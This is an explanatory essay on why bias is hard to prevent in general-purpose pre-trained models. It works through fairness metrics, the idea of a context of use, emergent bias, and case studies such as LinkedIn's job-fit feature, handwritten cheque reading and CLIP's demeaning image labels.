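# Pre-trained models without a fixed context of use, and why this makes bias hard to prevent

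## Pre-trained models and the measurement of bias

A pre-trained model is a machine learning model that one organisation trains on a large and varied body of data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen work with text, and similar models exist for images, sound and protein structures. Researchers also call them foundation models, and governments tend to call them general-purpose AI. The organisation that trains and releases a model is its developer. Anyone who puts the model to use in a particular application is a deployer, and one model may have thousands of deployers, from banks to schools.

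Sharing a model in this way saves a lot of money, but it makes bias harder to control. Whether a model treats people unfairly depends partly on what decisions its output is used for and whom they affect, and the developer often knows neither.

### From web text to a finished product

Developers train a language model on text, most of it from the web. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science for policymakers, describes collecting and cleaning that text as a large operation. During pre-training, which comes next, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word (strictly the next token, which may be only a piece of a word). The training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to make the right word slightly more probable. After an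 enormous number of these adjustments, the developer has what the report calls a base model, which has general knowledge but is not designed for a particular task.

This procedure rewards the model for reproducing regularities in the text, and some of those are stereotypes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, examined OntoNotes, a set of annotated texts that researchers use to train language systems. Over 80% of the people its gendered pronouns referred to were men, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely to include a job title as mentions of women. Web text is different and far larger, but there is little reason to expect it to be balanced.

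Pre-training is usually the stage that needs the most computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few companies can pay that, so most adapt somebody else's model.

One method of adaptation is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. This adjusts the model's weights for the task. Developers usually carry out a first round, for instance to turn a base model into an assistant that answers questions, and a deployer may add another with its own data. The other method is prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. The deployer writes instructions, sometimes with a few worked examples, and the model receives them with each new input. These standing instructions form the system prompt, which the user normally never sees.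 Where information appears in a prompt can also matter. *Position is Power* (2025) examines how the same demographic information has different effects in the system prompt and in the user's message.

Some developers publish a model's weights, which deployers download from model hubs, websites such as Hugging Face that host models from many developers. The small language models in *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) are available on Hugging Face under licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which permit almost any use. Other developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an interface that takes text from the deployer and returns text.

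LinkedIn, the professional networking site, has built a product that draws on both kinds of model. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LANTERN*, describe a feature that compares a member's profile with a job advertisement. It shows the member a fit of High, Medium or Low, with a written explanation on request. One of the models they name is Qwen2.5, which the Chinese company Alibaba pre-trained on general text and released with downloadable weights. To get from there to a judgement about job seekers, LinkedIn's engineers went through several steps:

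1. They gave profiles and job descriptions to a stronger proprietary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their prompt explained how to extract the qualifications from an advertisement and how to judge a profile against them. Long prompts produced inconsistent answers, so the engineers split the task into a sequence of shorter ones.
2. Expert annotators reviewed the answers and kept only the good ones.
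3. The engineers fine-tuned an in-house model on these examples. They mention Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights, as a model of the suitable size.
4. The in-house model then served as teacher to two smaller and faster models. One predicts the fit and the other writes the explanation.

In live use, the feature raised the rate at which members applied for jobs by 0.24%, a small effect on who applies for what. LinkedIn takes a similar approach in its tools for recruiters. It told Computer Weekly that off-the-shelf language models handle the nuances of specialised hiring poorly.

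In this chain, Alibaba and OpenAI are the developers and LinkedIn is the deployer. The label a job seeker sees depends on pre-trained models from both developers, because LinkedIn trained its in-house model on the proprietary model's outputs. Neither developer chose the task, wrote the criteria for a good fit or selected the people the label affects.

### What counts as bias

In statistics, a bias is any consistent deviation, harmful or not. Research on computer systems uses the word more narrowly. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) gives a standard definition, under which a system is biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. A system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on grounds that are "unreasonable or inappropriate".

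Both halves of the definition are necessary. One case in the same report is a mechanical voting machine that placed the ballot text well above the eye level of short voters, many of them elderly women. Even if nobody intended this, the machine was biased because it put the same people at a disadvantage every time and made it harder for them to vote. A machine that jammed at random would be faulty but not biased.

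The definition does not specify which grounds are unreasonable, which depends on the task. An employer may reasonably reject an applicant who cannot drive if the job is driving a van. Rejecting applicants for a desk job on the same grounds would be hard to defend, and it would disproportionately affect people with certain disabilities. A model that marks down every applicant without a driving licence is therefore acceptable for the van job but probably biased for the desk job, even though its output is the same.

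Researchers also separate two kinds of harm. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly. Representational harm arises when a system demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists. Hypothetically, a product like LinkedIn's would cause allocational harm if it gave women a lower fit label than equally qualified men and the women missed out on jobs as a result. It would cause representational harm if its explanations praised men for leadership and women for helpfulness when their experience was the same. Some taxonomies, including the one in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), add a third category for systems that work less well for some groups.

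Researchers disagree about how representational and allocational harms relate. *Reflections and New Directions* treats allocational bias as a direct consequence of representational bias, because a model that has absorbed a stereotype will distribute things accordingly. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, are more cautious. They surveyed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found that 30 gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. By contrast, 58 papers proposed techniques that targeted stereotyping. Many papers justified their work on stereotypes by its imagined effect on résumé filtering but did not measure that effect. Blodgett and colleagues argue that demeaning portrayals are harmful in themselves, so work on them needs no such justification.

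They seem right that the link needs evidence. A model with a stereotype about nurses could plausibly also misjudge applicants for nursing jobs, but measuring the stereotype does not show that it will. The survey covers work up to May 2020, so its counts describe the field's starting point better than its present state.

### Two measures of fairness in decisions

Allocational harm has the advantage of being countable. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines two measures that recur in the literature. Let A be a person's group, 0 or 1. Let Ŷ be the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for acceptance, and let Y be the true value that the decision is meant to predict, with Y = 1 for a qualified person.

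Demographic parity requires the same rate of acceptance in both groups:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula makes no mention of Y, so it takes no account of who is qualified.

Equalized odds requires the same rate of acceptance among people who are alike in qualification:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

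When y = 0, this equalises the false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified people the rule accepts. When y = 1, it equalises the share of qualified people the rule accepts, and therefore also the false negative rate, which is the share of qualified people it rejects.

Suppose that 100 people apply from each group, and that 60 are qualified in group 0 and 30 in group 1. The table compares two invented ways of choosing among them.

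| | Equal-error rule, group 0 | Equal-error rule, group 1 | Equal-share rule, group 0 | Equal-share rule, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 4 of 40 | 7 of 70 | 4 of 40 | 28 of 70 |
| Acceptance rate | 52% | 31% | 52% | 52% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

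The equal-error rule satisfies equalized odds, since each kind of error is equally common in the two groups. It fails demographic parity by 21 percentage points. It also fails the looser "80% rule" that Hardt and colleagues mention from the legal literature, under which one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Here the ratio is 31 to 52, or about 60%. The equal-share rule satisfies demographic parity by accepting 21 more unqualified people from group 1, so it fails equalized odds.

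The conflict is not an accident of these numbers. Write q for the share of a group that is qualified, t for the share of qualified people whom a rule accepts and f for its false positive rate. The acceptance rate in the group is then tq + f(1 − q). If t and f are the same in both groups, as equalized odds demands, the two acceptance rates differ by

(t − f)(q₀ − q₁)

which in the example is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This is zero only if the groups contain equal shares of qualified people, or if t equals f. In the latter case the rule accepts qualified people no more often than unqualified ones, and the employer might as well draw lots.

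Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity. First, it permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other, which is how the equal-share rule works. This can happen unintentionally when the training data contain few members of one group. Second, it rules out perfect prediction, because an employer who accepted exactly the qualified applicants would take 60 from one group and 30 from the other.

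These objections are strong if the record of who is qualified is sound, which equalized odds assumes. If Y comes from the ratings of past managers who undervalued group 1, then the figure of 30 is a product of discrimination, and a rule with equal error rates will perpetuate that discrimination. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use Y. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with different underlying causes, which might call for different verdicts on fairness, can produce the same joint distribution of group, decision and outcome. Statistics of this kind therefore cannot settle whether a rule is fair without knowledge of where the record came from.

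The measures also assume that a decision is being made. A base model produces text, so an acceptance rate can't be computed until a deployer has chosen a task, a population and a threshold. Even for LinkedIn's feature, one would first have to choose whether to count a Medium fit as a positive decision. These details are part of the context of use, which consists of the users, the affected people, the task, the decision and the surrounding institution.

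### Two tests of stereotyping

Before release, a developer can ask a model standard questions and check whether its answers follow stereotypes. Two such tests are especially common.

WinoBias tests whether a system can work out which person a pronoun refers to. Zhao and colleagues built it from 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) gives the example "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The test then swaps the pronoun's gender, and a system passes if it is equally accurate whether the right answer fits the stereotype for the occupation or goes against it.

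The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ; Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains over 58,000 multiple-choice questions about short scenes. In one scene, a girl and a boy stay behind after a mathematics class, and the question is who is bad at mathematics. In one version the scene gives no evidence, so the right answer is "unknown". In the other, the text supplies the answer, and the test shows whether a stereotype overrides it.

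Both tests measure stereotyping, so neither yields the acceptance and error rates in the table above. Researchers therefore distinguish between intrinsic bias, measured in the pre-trained model itself, and application bias, measured in the task for which someone uses the model. Zhao and colleagues write that their test, WinoBias, can show that a system is biased, but that a pass may not show that it is unbiased. Parrish and colleagues warn that theirs, BBQ, covers only stereotypes from English-speaking culture in the United States and is unlikely to be a valid measure for a model that works with very different text.

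## What a context of use is, and why these models are built without one

The term "context of use" comes from research on usability, the study of how well products work for the people who use them. The international standard ISO 9241-11, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines it as the "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment". Assessing bias also requires knowing who is affected and how harmful each kind of error is.

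### The parts of a context of use

Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to shortlist applicants for a job. The recruiter is the user, a term that in ISO's definition includes people who only use a system's output. The goal is the intended outcome, here a filled vacancy, and the task is the set of activities that leads to it, such as ranking 200 applications. Resources are things such as time, effort and money. The environment includes the software, the office, the company's procedures and the surrounding culture.

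ISO treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of a product. Software that suits this recruiter may be useless to one who has to use it on a phone in a noisy warehouse. Bias is also an outcome of use, as in the driving licence example.

The applicants have the most to lose, but they are not users because they never operate the system. ISO calls anyone affected by a decision a stakeholder and notes that using a system can harm any stakeholder. But its definition of context of use includes users and no other stakeholders. A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2014), calls for information about other stakeholder groups. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) point out in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* that designers frequently neglect people who are affected by a technology but do not use it.

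The harm an error does also depends on the setting. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) compares a résumé screen with a criminal court. A false negative in the résumé screen ends a candidate's chances, while a false positive gives the employer a little extra work, because an interview follows. In the court, a false positive can keep someone locked up.

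The invented equal-share rule accepted 4 of 40 unqualified people from group 0 and 28 of 70 from group 1. If acceptance means an interview, these errors waste some of the employer's time. If it means detention before trial, and "unqualified" means the person would have committed no crime, the rule jails 28 harmless people from group 1 and 4 from group 0. The false positive rates are the same in both cases, but the injustice is much greater in the second.

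For questions of bias, a context of use consists of the users, the people affected, the task and its goal, the decision being made, the consequences of each kind of error, and the surrounding institution and its resources.

### Four things that are easy to confuse with it

Training data are the examples a model learns from. They record the past, often in a different place from where the model is used. If a bank trained a model on loans it made in one city in 2015 and used it in another city ten years later, the context of use would be the second city in 2025.

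A task is only one part of the context of use, and machine learning researchers often use the word to mean just the form of the input and output. Selbst and colleagues observe that predicting whether someone will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee can all count as the same task, because each is a choice between two labels.

The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider sets this out in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The context of use is how the system is actually used, so it differs from the intended purpose whenever a deployer does something the provider didn't intend. The concept of intended purpose comes from product safety law, and CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define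 companies' EU regulatory burden* describes it as an awkward fit for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, rather than by any particular use.

A context window is the amount of text that a language model can process at once, which is different from a context of use. A deployer can use part of the window to describe the setting, for instance by writing that the model is helping a loan officer. That description may be wrong or incomplete, and the model still has no access to what the officer does with the answer.

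### Emergent bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), sorted bias by its origin. Simon and colleagues summarise the three kinds:

- Preexisting bias comes from society or from individuals who shape the design, and it mostly enters a system without anyone intending it. The shortage of women in the OntoNotes texts is an example.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of hardware and software, or from forcing human qualities into numbers. A program that measures experience in unbroken years of work, to take a hypothetical case, would mark down people who took parental leave.
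- Emergent bias arises in a context of use, typically some time after the design is complete.

Emergent bias arises either when society changes in ways the design does not reflect, such as new knowledge or new values, or when the people who use a system differ from the users its designers assumed. Friedman and Nissenbaum give the example of a cash machine that relies heavily on written instructions. If a bank installs it in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read, the machine puts them at a disadvantage, though it causes no such trouble elsewhere.

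In *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018) interpret emergent bias as feedback between a system and its surroundings. Their main example is predictive policing. Police use arrest records to decide where to patrol, make more arrests in those places, and then use the new records to send still more patrols there, whatever the true crime rate. This broadens the idea of emergent bias, because the feedback can happen even when the users are exactly the ones the designers expected.

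The original idea doesn't fit pre-trained models perfectly. A mismatch requires an assumption that can turn out to be false, such as the cash machine designers' assumption that customers could read. A developer who trains a model on web text for any purpose makes far fewer assumptions about users, so one could say that every application is a mismatch, or that none is. The scheme's categories also overlap somewhat, since it counts the use of algorithms from a different context as technical bias. But Friedman and Nissenbaum's practical point still applies. They thought that designers can almost always find preexisting and technical bias when they create or install a system, but that emergent bias can appear only once there is a context of use.

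### The portability trap

Programmers have good reason to prefer tools that work anywhere, since reusable code saves labour. Selbst and colleagues note that computer scientists also regard such code as more skilful and elegant, but argue that this preference leads to a "portability trap" when the aim is fairness. People take a tool designed for one social setting and apply it in another, where it misleads or does harm.

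They argue that any method for making decisions fair rests on assumptions about the world that hold in some settings and not in others. Equalized odds, for example, suits the assumption that the recorded data are close to the facts that matter. Demographic parity suits the assumption that the groups are, on the whole, alike with respect to the task, so that differences in the data reflect unequal treatment. A designer who wants a fair system must therefore find out which assumption holds in a particular court or company, and take account of the people and procedures around the model. The resulting system fits that setting and cannot simply be reused in others.

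The procedures matter because they can undo a guarantee. Suppose a tool sorts defendants into low, medium and high risk, and its makers guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some limit if judges follow its thresholds. Judges do not always follow them, and if a judge overrides the tool more often for one group, the disparity may exceed the limit even though the software works as designed.

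Moving a model within one field can cause the same problem, since two courts may have different concerns about fairness. Selbst and colleagues also think that statistical techniques for moving models between settings are not sufficient, because they represent a new setting as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which leaves out things like who can appeal against a decision.

The argument is persuasive against anyone who sells a portable tool as fair, but it does not show that a portable component makes a system unfair. Keyboards are portable, and banks are not expected to assess them for fairness before buying them. ISO/IEC's format for describing a context of use likewise excludes generic products. A pre-trained model is generic in this sense, but unlike a keyboard, it has learned associations about people. Deployers can supply the missing context by testing the model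 where they use it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends repeated measurement of this sort because a model may appear fair in one use and do harm in another, depending on the population, the decision and the larger system around it.

### A credit-scoring model for one lender

Credit scoring systems are an example of models with a fixed context of use. According to BankersOnline's trade guide *When You Use Credit Scores*, lenders developed most older systems for internal use. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022) sets the standard a system must meet to use an applicant's age as a predictor. The system's data must come from creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied for credit within a reasonable recent period. Its purpose must be to evaluate applicants with respect to the business interests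 of the lender using it, and the lender must revalidate it periodically.

A lender may buy a scoring system from someone else, but must validate the system on its own credit experience once it has enough. A system that fails this validation is no longer statistically sound "for that creditor", even if it remains sound for another. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, guidance from the US consumer finance regulator, suggests checking the system by working out how many borrowers fall behind on payments at each score level, or by comparing recent applicants with the population on which the lender validated the system.

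These rules fix the population, the decision, the period and the institution, but they do not make the model fair. The costs they mention, such as bad debts and operating expenses, are the lender's, and the rules do not require anyone to count the harm to a good applicant whom the lender rejects. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes married couples' complaint that the Apple Card gave each wife a much lower credit limit than her husband. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on gender. Both sides at least knew what decision they were disputing and could compare the limits.

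Credit scoring has also moved towards reuse. Credit bureaus can sell scores to many lenders, partly because those scores ignore age and so fall outside the definition. But a bureau score still serves one kind of decision, while language models have a much wider range of uses.

### Why pre-trained models have no fixed context

The difference begins with what each model learns to do. A lender that builds its own model can choose it to minimise a cost of roughly this form:

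cost = a × (loans that default) + b × (good applicants rejected)

The lender sets a and b according to what each error costs. A language model in pre-training minimises a different quantity, summed over all the text:

loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The formula has no term for a decision, an applicant or the harm an error would cause, so a wrong guess in a medical record counts the same as an equally wrong guess in a recipe. *General-purpose AI models*, an explanation by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts a specialised model that finds faults in components on a production line with a general-purpose model, whose training has no specific task defined in advance. When developers later fine-tune a model, they add preferences about good answers, but usually for an assistant that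 anyone may use for almost anything.

The training data are equally unspecific. A lender can list the people in its records and ask whether next year's applicants will resemble them. Nobody can make such a list for web text, which includes people who write a great deal, people whom others write about and fictional characters, in proportions that haven't been measured well. There is therefore no defined population in which to measure a group's error rate.

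Developers have a financial reason to leave the context of use open. Few single applications could earn back the cost of training a leading model. If a model costs $300 million to train, a single deployer would have to pay all of it, while 3,000 deployers could cover it by paying $100,000 each. Each restriction to a particular context reduces the number of customers who share the cost.

Developers and buyers also judge a pre-trained model by how well it transfers to new tasks. Anthis and colleagues attribute much of the excitement about language models to their flexibility across populations and uses. They contrast this with earlier work on fairness, where each system's use was self-evident. Tuning a model to one hospital's patients would probably improve it for that hospital, but would do little to raise its scores on a broad set of tests and might lower some of them.

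After release, a developer sees only part of how its model is used and what effects it has. A company that publishes a model's weights may never learn who has downloaded them or why. One that sells access through an interface receives the text that deployers send, but it does not usually learn whether an applicant got the job or a patient got the treatment. Anthis and colleagues stress that users and outside researchers, in turn, lack information about training data, so the people who know the context often know little about the model. Documentation and legal duties can give each side some of the information it lacks.

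Developers can still know something about how people will use their models, though whether they could foresee the important uses is a separate question. Models also differ in how fixed their context of use is. A developer that sells its own product for reading X-rays, for example, has chosen a context and can test for it.

### A digit reader that misreads cheques

*Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) gives a small, measurable example of what is lost when a test has no context. The models learn to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each showing a single digit. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes MNIST as a benchmark meant from the beginning for comparing methods. The best models now classify 99.87% of the test digits correctly.

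Wagstaff trained seven standard classifiers on MNIST and tested them on three more realistic tasks: reading 10,000 US postal codes, 10,000 artificial cheque amounts between $0.05 and $76,805.81, and 10,000 times of day. All the digits in a number came from the same writer. Each classifier read the digits one by one, and a program joined the answers. The table shows the share of single digits, postal codes and cheque amounts that four of the classifiers misread.

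| Classifier | Single digits | Postal codes | Cheque amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 200 trees | 2.9% | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Support vector machine | 2.1% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Neural network, 5 layers | 1.3% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Neural network, 7 layers | 0.8% | 3.0% | 3.3% |

Errors rise because one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong. If a classifier misreads a share e of single digits, and each digit is equally hard, it misreads a share 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ of k-digit numbers. For the support vector machine, this gives an error rate of 6% for an amount like $7.52 and 14% for one like $76,805.81. In *Unfit for intended use*, a lecture on the same work, Wagstaff (2025) reports that this classifier and the seven-layer network both do worse on longer amounts. The support vector machine is also unexpectedly weak on amounts that begin with 8.

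The formula is only a rough guide. It predicts that the support vector machine will misread 9.9% of five-digit postal codes, but it misread 7.0% of them. Postal codes contain a different mix of digits from MNIST, and the classifier is probably better at some digits than others. So even the overall error rate in a new use can't be worked out from the general test.

All seven classifiers also overestimated cheque amounts on average, which could leave the person who wrote the cheque overdrawn. The support vector machine added an average of $27.67 per cheque. Its misreadings totalled $434,309.73, and the largest, at $70,000, made up about a sixth of that sum. The exact dollar figures therefore depend heavily on individual cheques, but the agreement among seven classifiers makes the tendency to overestimate more credible.

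A likely cause is that amounts of money often begin with 1. Wagstaff generated the cheques using the Newcomb–Benford law, an observed regularity in which the first digit is n with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/n), so about 30% of amounts start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. A classifier that misreads a leading 1 will nearly always replace it with a larger digit. Reading $10,000 as $70,000 adds $60,000, while on the MNIST test, mistaking a 1 for a 7 counts as one error in 10,000.

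Which classifier is best depends on what its errors cost. The seven-layer network does best on the general test and misreads the fewest cheques, but the five-layer network is the better choice for a bank because its errors have the lowest total, average and maximum cost in dollars.

Wagstaff also looked for bias by region, using the first two digits of each postal code. The support vector machine's error ranged from 1% in part of Massachusetts to 13% in Puerto Rico. The seven-layer network did better nationally but 5 percentage points worse than the support vector machine in a region covering parts of Colorado and Wyoming. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because dividing 10,000 codes among up to 100 regions leaves only about 100 in each. A classifier with a true error rate of 7% everywhere could by chance show errors from about 1% to 13% across that many regions. Establishing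 which regions really have higher error would take a larger sample.

The cheques are also artificial. A program assembled the numbers from separate digits, which census employees and Maryland high school students wrote by hand, mostly around 1990. The classifiers are far smaller and more specialised than a modern pre-trained model, so the percentages are not evidence about language models.

The reason the general test missed the problem does apply to them. A single digit has no position in a number, no value in dollars and no address, so over-reading and regional error are undefined on MNIST. Collecting a million more single digits would not change that. Reading cheques was not an obscure use either, since it was one of the original reasons for collecting such data.

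## The argument that developers cannot foresee biased uses

If bias can depend on a context that does not exist until somebody puts a model to use, it seems to follow that the developer cannot know in advance where the model will be biased. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Whether a model's behaviour is harmful bias depends on the context of use.
2. The developer does not know the contexts of use when it trains the model.
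3. Guessing or listing contexts does not solve this, because no list could cover enough of them.
4. Therefore the developer cannot anticipate the applications that produce bias.

Developers have made versions of this argument. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, argues that a large model's general performance is predictable, but its specific abilities and the inputs it will receive are not. It concludes that people can easily adapt language models for purposes "not anticipated by their creators". *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger et al., 2021), written mostly by people at OpenAI, calls the uses of CLIP, an image model, "wide and unpredictable".

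Testers have a similar complaint. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) compares testing these models with testing automated driving. Car engineers describe the conditions in which a driving function has to work, then search that description systematically for weak points. Mock and colleagues think it "practically impossible" to describe the possible inputs of a foundation model in the same way.

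As it stands, the argument's conclusion goes further than its premises. If no list covers every context, the developer will miss some biased applications but may still foresee others, including the worst ones. Similarly, a doctor can vaccinate a child against measles without foreseeing every illness the child will have.

### What "cannot" might mean

The word "cannot" in the conclusion has at least three possible meanings, and they excuse the developer to very different degrees.

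The argument may mean that foresight is impossible in principle, because the relevant facts do not exist yet. A developer training a model in 2021 could not have tested it on the rules of a benefit scheme that a government would invent in 2025. Emergent bias that follows a change in society is unforeseeable in this sense.

The argument may also mean that there are too many combinations to check. Suppose a developer wanted to cover 50 tasks in 40 countries, for 10 groups of affected people and 5 kinds of institution. That makes 100,000 contexts, which would require 50 million test questions at 500 per context. A large company could probably afford to run them. Writing them would be harder, since somebody would have to know the right answers for each country and institution.

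Developers may fail to anticipate a biased use only because nobody looked for it. Their failure doesn't necessarily mean that they could not have anticipated the use, although the two claims are easy to confuse.

Some of the evidence for unpredictability concerns what developers can know before training a model, although the argument depends on what they can know before releasing it. Ganguli and colleagues point out that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while a version with 13 billion managed 8% and one with 175 billion managed 80%. Anyone who had seen only the small models would not have expected this. But developers can test addition on the finished model in minutes, so although the result may surprise them, they can discover it before release.

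Whether one technical fix could make a model fair for every later task is a mathematical question, and the answer does not depend on how much a developer can foresee.

### An image model whose users write the labels

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a good test of the first premise because its users choose the categories it sorts images into. One part of the model turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with text so that the two lists are similar when the image and text belong together. To sort photographs, a user types a set of labels, and CLIP gives each photograph the label whose numbers are most similar to the photograph's. Anyone can therefore make a new classifier by typing a few words, without providing example images.

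In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran the model on 10,000 photographs of people from FairFace, a collection that records each person's race, gender and age group. Their labels included 14 ordinary ones, which combined seven racial categories with "man" or "woman". They added three labels related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). The non-human labels were always wrong, and nothing in a portrait can justify the crime labels.

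CLIP gave 4.9% of the images a non-human label. It gave 16.5% of the men a crime-related label, against 9.8% of the women. Agarwal and colleagues report these percentages by race:

| Race in FairFace | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
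| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The results in the non-human column match a very old racist insult, and a developer could have predicted them. The crime column is more surprising, since white and Indian faces have the highest rates. One possible reason is that a face gets a crime label only if that label fits better than every race and gender label, so a group whose racial label fits closely will rarely get one. If so, the 1.3% rate for East Asian faces is poor evidence about how strongly CLIP associates them with crime.

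The researchers also noticed that people under 20 were the most likely to get either kind of degrading label. They added the label "child" and ran the test again. The table shows the percentage of each age group that received a crime-related or non-human label.

| Age | Original labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
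| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

Adding the label "child" could not have raised the rate of demeaning labels for any age group. CLIP gives each image the label with the highest similarity to it, and adding "child" leaves the existing similarities unchanged, so the new label can only take images away from the others. It is more informative that the rates fell unevenly, by 30.7 percentage points for ages 3 to 9 but by no more than 1.3 points for any group aged 20 or over. Young children went from being the age group in the table that received demeaning labels most often to the one that received them least often.

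Other choices by the user have similar effects. Radford and colleagues had CLIP label photographs of members of the US Congress from a list of occupations, keeping every label whose probability passed a threshold. At a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) uses a photograph of a man and a woman to show that drawing a circle around a person can also lead CLIP to choose unwanted labels from a set that includes "missing person" and "suspected murderer". The paper suggests this happens because CLIP's training data contained missing person reports or police footage with people marked in them.

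All this supports the first premise, and a stronger claim as well. The deployer's situation can affect how we should judge a given output, and it can also change the output itself and which group it harms.

The experiment gives less support to the conclusion that developers cannot foresee biased uses. The similarity between a five-year-old's face and the words "suspicious person" was the same with and without the label "child", which merely hid it. A developer can measure such similarities without knowing which labels a deployer will choose. OpenAI's own researchers ran this test and published the results. They describe their experiments as illustrations, not a comprehensive check, and because they chose the offensive labels themselves, the percentages do not measure how often real users met such results. But they did foresee that somebody might use CLIP to classify people, and they found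 a serious fault by testing for one.

### Faults that are wrong almost anywhere

Some biases are faults in any context. A model that produces racial slurs unprompted is faulty whether it is used in a bank, a school or a video game. The words themselves have legitimate uses, such as in software that detects abuse or in a historian's accurate quotation, but in those cases the user has asked for them.

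Developers can measure this sort of fault before they know how a model will be used. Ganguli and colleagues had language models of different sizes generate text and scored it for toxicity, which they define as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. Toxicity rose smoothly with size, so a developer could have predicted this harmful tendency in its next model by extending the trend from earlier ones.

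Poor accuracy for speakers of some dialects is a similar case. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* cites evidence that speech recognition systems consistently do worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Errors in a shopping list are a nuisance, but errors in a transcript of a court hearing can enter the official record and affect a judgment. The harm depends on the setting, but the fault is the same in both, and so is the remedy of recognising those speakers better. To find the fault, a developer needs recordings from speakers of several dialects and correct transcripts, but doesn't need to know that a court will use the system.

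Such faults hardly matter in some settings. Mock and colleagues contrast automated lending, where the requirements for fairness are high, with quality control in a factory, where they are usually lower. A program that inspects machine parts doesn't need to understand speech. But improving a model's recognition of a dialect does the factory no harm, so a developer can do it without knowing who the customer will be.

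This is not true of every bias. Collecting better recordings can't settle whether unequal acceptance rates are unfair, or whether a false positive is worse than a false negative. The first premise holds for such decisions but not for slurs and dialects.

### What developers can see

The second premise was closer to the truth when these models were new. Developers now train one model after another, and those who sell access have records of how people used the last model when they train the next.

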